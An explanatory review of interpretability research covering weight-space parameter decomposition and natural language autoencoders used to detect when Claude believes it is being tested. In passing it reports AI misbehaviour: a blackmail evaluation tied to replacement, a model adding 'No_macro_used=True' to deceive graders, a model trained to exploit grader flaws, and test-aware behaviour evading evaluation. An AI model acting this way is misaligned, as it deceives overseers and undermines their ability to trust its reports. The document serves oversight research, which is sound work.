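Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and decomposed its 24 main weight matrices. They allowed for 38,912 pieces, and the decomposition used 9,972. On average, 205 were important at each token.

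The table shows how well the model predicts text with only some of the pieces and without the remainder $\Delta$. The last column gives the point in training when the original model had the same loss.

| What remains | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important pieces, others at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
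| Pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about an eighth of its training, so the important pieces are missing much of what it learned later. Such results are rarely reported for other methods. The only comparison Bushnaq and colleagues found was OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-4, for which the equivalent fraction was 10% when it replaced a single layer.

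With the same number of active parts, VPD predicted text better than transcoders trained in the usual way. This comparison favours VPD because it trains on the model's final output, while transcoders usually train on each layer separately. When both had the same objective, VPD did not consistently do better, although its results depended less on which objective the researchers used for the test.

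The evidence on feature splitting is clearer. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with half, twice and four times the original number of available pieces, and the number it used stayed about the same. Transcoders given more latents used more of them, and the researchers confirmed that many of the extra latents were splits of existing ones.

VPD can also divide attention layers, which the transcoder graphs take as given. Each attention head sets its attention weights by comparing two lists of numbers, called queries and keys. Head 1 in the model's second layer puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so researchers would normally call it a "previous token head". VPD found one piece in the query weights and one in the key weights that together direct attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other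 query pieces had little effect. The pair of pieces is therefore a more natural unit here than the head, which also does other things, such as attending to punctuation.

### Six pieces or 150

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the pieces behind this prediction in two ways.

A search for the smallest set of pieces that still predicts "her" returned six, on two routes. One route carries information about being female from "princess" to the next token, and the other detects "lost" and promotes object pronouns. With only these six pieces, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895, but an adversarial choice of strengths for the other pieces cuts it to less than 0.0005. A search for a set that withstands such choices returned 150 pieces, and the probability of "her" under adversarial choices was then 0.443.

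The small graph has a problem even if no real input sets thousands of pieces to the worst possible strengths. It gives "her" a higher probability than the full model does, so it must leave out whatever lowers that probability in the full model.

A second example gives better evidence for the adversarial test. After "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. Removing the relevant second-layer attention pieces from the full model reduces this to 0.015. When the same pieces are removed from the graph, the probability stays near 1 if all unimportant pieces are off, but falls to 0.021 with adversarial strengths. The adversarial result is close to the full model's, while the simpler test would have led researchers to think that these pieces don't matter. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits have the same flaw, because the methods that found them did not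 use adversarial removal.

### Turning every emoticon into a surprised face

If a piece has one role, changing it should change only that role. Bushnaq and colleagues picked a piece that is important on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but not on colons elsewhere. They replaced its write direction with one that promotes the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

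They compared this edit with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a standard way of retraining a model by adding a small matrix to its weights. A LoRA trained on ten examples did less damage than the edit to the 20 tokens on either side of the emoticon, but more to text elsewhere. A LoRA trained on 947 examples did less damage than the edit in both places. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* emphasises that the edit needed no training, but the decomposition it relies on did. The researchers chose emoticons because the model had a few pieces devoted to them, so other edits may be harder.

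### Choices that affect the pieces

The rank-one form is not enough to keep mechanisms apart. Suppose two unrelated mechanisms write in the same direction $U$ but read different directions, $V_1$ and $V_2$. Their sum is

$$U V_1^{\top} + U V_2^{\top} = U (V_1 + V_2)^{\top},$$

which is also rank-one, so training could store both in a single piece. VPD discourages this with a penalty that grows slightly faster than the share of tokens on which a piece is important. A piece needed on 2% of tokens therefore costs more than two pieces needed on 1% each. Bushnaq and colleagues found that this worked but have no reason to think it is the best penalty, and they say that nobody has a principled measure of how simple a piece is. A different penalty could give different pieces.

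Some mechanisms also need more than one piece, such as the matrix that passes on two numbers. Its pieces are not unique, because they can read either (1, 0) and (0, 1) or (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Grouping the two pieces into one mechanism would remove the ambiguity. Bushnaq and colleagues have a method for grouping pieces, but they did not tune it carefully and rarely used it. It also considers only pieces that are important at the same token, so it could miss an attention mechanism whose query and key pieces act at different tokens.

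Adversarial removal may also be too strict. Even pieces that play no part on an input usually respond to it slightly, and an optimiser can add up these small responses until they change the output, so a good decomposition could fail. VPD's own decomposition fails if the search is long enough. The KL divergence between its predictions and the original model's, which is 0 when they are identical, is 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160.

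Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much of this is harmless noise and how much is a sign of wrong pieces. They suggest requiring robustness only to removals that someone might want to make. That makes sense for editing, but it makes faithfulness depend on the intended use. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes a more basic doubt about the whole approach, which is that a network's mechanisms may not simply add up in its weights.

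### Tests since May 2026

In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decomposed only the parts of a model that handle chosen inputs. From the same 67-million-parameter model, they extracted 1,638 pieces that handle CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. This took about 7% of the computation needed for the full decomposition. A model made of only these pieces predicted CSS much as the original did but failed on everything else. On English text, it tended to repeat "the". Sharkey also helped develop VPD, so this is not a fully independent test of the method.

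Their most convincing result is an edit to a larger, 12-layer model. Python programmers usually write "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". Vigouroux and Sharkey found pieces specific to each phrase and swapped the write directions within each of two pairs. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and its predictions on other text hardly changed. Training had tested only whether pieces could be removed, so the swap is evidence that the pieces read and write what they appear to. But short memorised phrases are an easy case, and the researchers tried no other swaps.

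They also report that the full decomposition of the 67-million-parameter model changes with the random seed. Between two runs, the best-matching pieces have an average similarity of only 0.51 in what they read and 0.48 in what they write. Mechanisms that need several pieces would account for some of the disagreement, but nobody has measured how much.

Redundancy is another weakness, because when either of two mechanisms in a model is enough to do the same job, minimality favours dropping one. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy model to copy a number in two separate layers, and their method missed many of the duplicate pieces. They found signs of the same problem in the CSS pieces. Someone who used such a decomposition to delete dangerous knowledge from a model might leave a second copy behind.

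The least favourable results come from *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, University of Florida, 2026), which applied VPD to one weight matrix in each of three models. The paper compared VPD with a transcoder and with a new method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), which ties each weight piece to a latent learned from the activations. In the intruder test, a language model is given four texts on which one piece is active and a fifth on which another piece is active, and must pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. In the editing test, a score of 1 means that removing the chosen pieces affects the target feature no more selectively than removing random ones.

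| | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder test: VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Intruder test: transcoder | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| Intruder test: ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Editing: VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Editing: transcoder | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Editing: ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |

On the two larger models, VPD's pieces were about as hard to interpret as random groups of texts. Cao and colleagues think this is because VPD scores a piece mainly by its effect on the model's final output, which is many layers away in a large model. Also training VPD to reproduce the matrix's own output helped only a little.

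VPD may still work on large models despite these results. Its developers decomposed all the matrices of their model together and published detailed advice on tuning, while Cao and colleagues ran it on single matrices as a baseline for their own method. The editing test also defines its targets as latents of a sparse autoencoder, which favours methods built around activations. But VPD also did badly on the intruder test, which does not have this bias. So far, the evidence for VPD comes from small models.

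ASPD's success complicates the argument that led to parameter decomposition. Apollo's researchers had warned that activations alone can mislead, but Cao and colleagues use activations to choose among the many possible decompositions of a weight matrix. ASPD does not rely on activations alone, because it also requires its pieces to reproduce what the matrix does. However, it drops VPD's requirements that the pieces add up to the original weights and withstand removal in any combination, because these requirements had mixed or negative effects on the scores. ASPD's pieces are easier to interpret and edit than VPD's, but they have not had to pass the test that distinguished the six-piece explanation of "her" from the one with 150.

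## Natural language autoencoders: measuring whether a model believes it is being tested

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and weight decomposition produce thousands of parts that researchers then have to label. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a method that describes activations directly in English, and used it to estimate how often Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested without saying so. Developers rely on tests to predict how a model will act in real use, and those predictions may be wrong if the model acts differently because it recognises a test.

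### From an activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, call their system a natural language autoencoder (NLA). It contains two language models that start as copies of the target, the model under study. A verbalizer receives one activation from the target's residual stream, in place of a word in its prompt, and writes a short explanation of it. A reconstructor reads only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activation. Training lowers the reconstruction error

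$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl\|h - \hat h(z)\bigr\|^2,$$

where $h$ is the activation, $z$ the explanation and $\hat h(z)$ the rebuilt activation. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by trial and error, with a higher reward for explanations that lead to a closer reconstruction.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2},$$

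where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Suppose a model has only two activations, (1, 0) when it reads about cats and (0, 1) when it reads about dogs, and both are equally common. Each has a squared distance of 0.5 from their average. If the verbalizer writes "cat" or "dog" and the reconstructor turns these words into (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), the error is 0.08 and the FVE is 0.84.

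This score doesn't depend on what the words mean. The verbalizer could write "dog" for the cat activation and "cat" for the dog activation, and the FVE would still be 0.84 as long as the reconstructor had learned the same swap. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves more generally that a consistent relabelling leaves every reconstruction score unchanged, so no such score can show that an explanation means what a reader takes it to mean.

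Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep the text readable by starting training with summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They gave Opus many snippets of text and asked it to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the target's activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This gives an FVE of 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to 0.6–0.8, with a penalty if the verbalizer's writing drifts too far from its initial style. In some early runs without the summaries, the explanations became garbled even though the FVE rose.

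### From a transcript to a percentage

To measure awareness of being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turn each transcript into a yes or no.

1. *Sample.* They pick 50 random tokens from Claude's responses. The verbalizer writes up to about 500 tokens for every activation, so reading a whole transcript would usually cost too much.
2. *Explain.* The verbalizer explains the activation at each of the 50 tokens.
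3. *Grade.* An automated grader judges whether each explanation shows awareness of a test. The phrase "this is a safety evaluation context" counts, but a mention of an Indian chemistry exam format does not, because it only describes the task. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand, and the grader agreed with them on 97%.
4. *Flag.* A transcript counts as aware if at least one of its 50 explanations does.

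Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the method, reports a rate of 16% on a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while writing code, such as deleting important files. Claude never said in these transcripts that it suspected a test. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% on conversations from real users of claude.ai. It was above 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten Claude never mentioned being tested.

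These percentages depend heavily on the rule that one explanation is enough. If flags occurred independently, sampling 200 tokens instead of 50 would raise a rate of 26% to 70%. The same arithmetic makes the low rate on real conversations more impressive, because a rate under 1% for 50 explanations implies that fewer than about one in 5,000 explanations is a false alarm. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions.

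The measurement also misses cases. In one test, Claude learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, and the researchers check whether it resorts to blackmail. The NLA detected awareness of being tested less often than Claude wrote that it suspected a test. A sample of fifty random tokens can easily miss the short passage where Claude writes this, but even the explanations for tokens next to such passages did not mention a test.

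### Validating a measure of something unobservable

Nobody can check the NLA's result by observing what Claude believes. Psychologists have the same problem with anxiety and intelligence, as physicists once did with temperature. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed a solution called construct validity. They defined an unobservable quantity, or construct, by its expected relations to other constructs and to things people can observe (Freiesleben 2026, *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*). A measure gains support when its results follow those relations. For example, scores on a questionnaire about exam anxiety should rise in the week before an exam and fall after a successful treatment. If they don't, either the questionnaire or the theory is flawed.

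Denny Borsboom later proposed a stricter standard, under which the construct must exist and differences in it must cause the differences in scores. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask instead whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score. Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's approach for language models, because it is hard to show that a model has an internal attribute like reasoning. But Borsboom's standard is the relevant one for asking whether Claude has a hidden belief, because that question is about whether the construct exists.

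Fraser-Taliente and colleagues follow Cronbach and Meehl's approach, although they can test only a few relations. They change three things that should affect whether Claude believes it is being tested.

| Change | Expected effect on measured awareness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Use evaluations instead of real conversations | Higher | Higher on most evaluations |
| Steer Claude's activations towards or away from awareness | Higher or lower | As expected on all six evaluations tried |
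| Rewrite test prompts to be more realistic | Lower | Equal or lower on all eleven, with several differences within noise |

The comparison with real conversations makes it unlikely that the verbalizer just mentions tests at random. Measured awareness was low even in real conversations with harmful requests or attempted jailbreaks, so alarming content alone does not explain the results. The measurement flagged two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's use of Claude Code, its programming tool. In both, people were discussing how to design evaluations, which suggests that the measurement can mistake discussion of testing for a model's belief that it is being tested.

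The realism edits help rule out the task's subject as an explanation. One edit turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to identify it, while keeping the data and the four possible answers the same.

In the steering experiment, the researchers computed the difference between Claude's activations on a prompt saying it was being tested and its activations on a matched control prompt. They then added or subtracted this difference while Claude worked on ordinary evaluations. The wording of the evaluations stayed the same, so it cannot explain the change in measured awareness. But the difference might represent the idea of a test without representing the belief that Claude is currently being tested.

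*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out a rival explanation that none of the three experiments can rule out. Claude may represent that a prompt looks artificial, or that it has the format of a benchmark, and this representation would respond to the experimental changes in the same way as a belief that it is being tested. To distinguish the two, researchers would need prompts that look like tests but come from real use, such as an exam question pasted in by a student. They could also study the belief's effects, since all three experiments manipulate only its supposed causes. If measured awareness reflects a belief that affects Claude's behavior, it should help predict when Claude will behave differently than it does in real use.

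### Editing an explanation to change behaviour

Interventions offer more direct evidence that explanations reflect something the model uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the end of that line, the explanation mentioned "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. They edited the explanation, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They then passed both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference $\Delta$ between the two results to change the target's activation:

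$$h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}.$$

With a large enough strength $\alpha$, Claude stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house". This worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edit put the word "mouse" into the explanation, so it might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. Claude had to name an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation and applied the resulting difference in activation at a single token of the prompt. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often than after a random change to the activation.

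Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as evidence that the explanation captures Claude's belief about the reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* suggests more modestly that the edit works much like a prompt with the opposite instruction. The experiment shows that the altered direction affects the choice, but not whether it represents a belief, a copy of the instructions or a tendency to give a certain answer. The underlying behaviour is also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

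NLA explanations have also suggested hypotheses that researchers later confirmed by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations referred to Russian long before the model wrote any, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492, but Claude reported the correct answer, 491. The explanations suggested that Claude had worked out the answer beforehand, and an attribution graph supported this.

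The explanations also agree well with sparse autoencoders, but the verbalizer's claims are often more specific than the latents that support them. The agreement is therefore better evidence for the general theme of a claim than for its details.

### Invented details and private codes

Many of the details in NLA explanations are false. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text about a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly described a passage about someone's real name, but gave the wrong names: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Researchers call this confabulation. In all four of the NLAs tested, which were for public models, the source text contradicted or did not support more than 75% of the claims. A language model could still use the explanations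 to pick the correct continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time.

An unsupported claim can still be right about the model. The explanation mentioned "rabbit" before the word appeared in the couplet, and the steering experiment suggests that the claim was right. But the singer example shows why nobody should trust a specific claim without other evidence.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that, for the Opus 4.6 NLA, about 64% of claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% for names and 24% for details. True claims are more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens, so Anthropic's researchers look for repeated themes and place little weight on a claim that appears once. The awareness measurement has the advantage of counting a broad theme, but it counts that theme even if only one of 50 explanations mentions it.

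Zhang and Turner tested how much the starting summaries matter. They trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, one with ordinary summaries and one with summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with falsehoods.

| Starting summaries | FVE after training | Plausible claims after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The reconstructions were almost equally good, although nearly everything in the second NLA's explanations was implausible. This is partly because Claude still quoted the last word of each text correctly when told to write falsehoods, and that word is especially useful for reconstructing the activation. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of the summaries, which is about the last word, reached an FVE of 0.67.

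In a more encouraging experiment, Zhang and Turner added a sentence about the need to destroy Carthage to every summary. Reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps, because a sentence that is the same in every summary cannot help to rebuild an activation. Mentions of testing in the starting summaries might remain. If they appeared mainly with artificial-looking text, they would help the reconstructor whether or not the target believed anything about a test.

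More training does not reliably make explanations more truthful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, while Zhang and Turner saw plausible claims fall from 21% to 7.6%. Lek and colleagues found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved in three models, and they trace part of the problem to the reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. If it points left or right, the explanation "horizontal" correctly rules out half the options. But the reconstructor's best single guess is the average of the remaining options, and the average of left and right is zero, the same as the average of all four. The guess does not improve, so the verbalizer gets no reward for this information.

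Their alternative gives the reconstructor the explanation and a noisy copy of the activation, and rewards explanations that help it remove the noise. Now "horizontal" is useful because it rules out the vertical options that the noisy copy leaves open. On the same three models, this reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78–84% to 61–73%, while the explanations remained about as useful.

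The verbalizer and reconstructor could also develop a private code, like the swapped "cat" and "dog". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE dropped only slightly, which is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording or order. But these tests would not detect swapped meanings, because a faithful translation would preserve the swap.

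In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) looked for such swaps in artificial data where the correct description was known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstruction came to depend on false statements. A separately trained reconstructor mostly ignored them, which shows that they worked as a code between the original pair. On a public NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, Dingeto changed one claim at a time and found that the reconstruction got worse for only about 2% of specific claims. That is a lower bound, because the test also missed most cases of a topic known to be in the activation. Denamganaï compared reconstructors on two public NLAs and found signs of a private convention in Gemma's but not in Qwen's.

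### Whose knowledge is in the text?

The most serious objection is that the verbalizer may be guessing. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview had to avoid macros (reusable shortcuts in code) but used one anyway, and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The explanations described the line as a trick to mislead whoever graded the work. But a person who read the script might guess the same without seeing the activations. The verbalizer is a capable language model and can infer a good deal about the text from an activation, so it could recognise a benchmark problem and write what a model would probably think about it.

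*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this objection on two other methods before NLAs existed. One, Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), trains a model to answer questions about activations. On standard questions, such as which currency a country uses, LIT averaged 64% with Llama 3. The same model also averaged 64% when it read the text and the question without any activations. Success on these questions is therefore not evidence that a method reads anything beyond the input text.

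Li and colleagues then made up people with invented countries, foods and hobbies, and trained only the target on their biographies. A verbalizer could answer questions about these people only by using information in the target's activations, and both methods scored zero. When the researchers also trained the verbalizer on a set of such people, with at most ten possible answers to each question, LIT averaged 24%. When they trained only the verbalizer on them, LIT averaged 27%. The verbalizer seems to have matched the names to what it had learned in its own training.

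These methods do not learn by reconstruction, so the results may not carry over to NLAs, but they bear on one of Anthropic's best results. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on a fictional study describing supposed flaws in the system that grades AI answers, then trained it to exploit them. An automated auditor without access to the training data discovered this motive 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of this model, so its own weights also contained knowledge of the study. An NLA for a later layer mentioned individual flaws but not the general idea of exploiting them, which is some evidence that the verbalizer was not only repeating information from its own weights.

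Activations that no text produced allow a cleaner test. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) combines the activations of words from an analogy so that the result should point to the missing word. Explanations of the combination named the missing word 80–87% of the time at one position. The rate was higher (91–95%) among explanations that left out two of the input words, so the verbalizer was not just mentioning an input word and then a related one. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave a verbalizer the directions of sparse autoencoder latents and sometimes got back descriptions that matched the existing labels, though they stress that this was an informal trial. Both results suggest that verbalizers can read a direction without a text, but neither test involved a belief.

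Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, report evidence that explanations can contain information missing from the target model's own answers. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. For almost every wording of the question, it did better when given NLA explanations of its own activations than when given the document. The activations must have contained useful clues, although the verbalizer may have helped interpret them. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did better still from the text alone, so an explanation may reveal information in a weak model's activations without adding anything a strong model couldn't get from the text.

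### What explanations add to the transcript

For monitoring, an explanation must let a reader tell a true account of the model from a false one. Denamganaï wrote a short true description of each of about 190 conversations and made false versions by changing one or two claims. A language model then tried to pick out the true version. With the NLA's explanations, it scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, where 0% means no better than with evidence from the wrong conversation and 100% means perfect. With the transcript, it scored 92–100%. The explanations were much more useful for identifying which conversation an activation came from, with scores of 58–74% for Qwen.

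Those questions can be answered from the transcript, so Denamganaï also tested one that can't, which was whether a hint had caused a model's answer. The two models answered multiple-choice questions with the hint and again without it to establish this. A linear probe could detect the hint's effect from the activations, but the explanations never mentioned the hint, and readers learned little from them. On Bazzani and Mossing's own test of whether a misleading hint had influenced an answer, scores improved early in NLA training but not later, and none of their changes to the method helped.

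Activation oracles, which answer a researcher's questions about activations, did not solve the problem. An oracle is trained on questions with known answers, so a researcher can ask it about something specific, such as whether the model suspects a test. But the question can also suggest the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question shifted scores by about 10%, and that their oracles confidently made up explanations. In Denamganaï's test with true and false descriptions, reading an oracle's answer scored 19%.

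*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) compared NLAs with activation oracles and sparse autoencoders. In one example, Gemma misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts because of the names "max" and "min", but only once in 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 many such transcripts and asked whether a particular edit would change the model's behaviour. None of the three methods improved its predictions over the transcript alone. For edits that did change the behaviour, the NLA's text explicitly linked cause and effect in only 0.6% of cases. Three of the four authors work at Anthropic, which developed NLAs.

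Editing a test to make it more realistic raises a similar question about cause and effect, so these results are a reason for caution about measured awareness too. But Karvonen and colleagues did not test for awareness specifically, and a broad theme such as awareness may be easier to put into words than the cause of an error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe might also detect awareness that Claude does not mention. It would be useful to compare the autoencoder with a probe and with a reader who has only the transcript, especially on realistic tests and artificial-looking requests from real users, where a prompt's format does not show whether it is a test.
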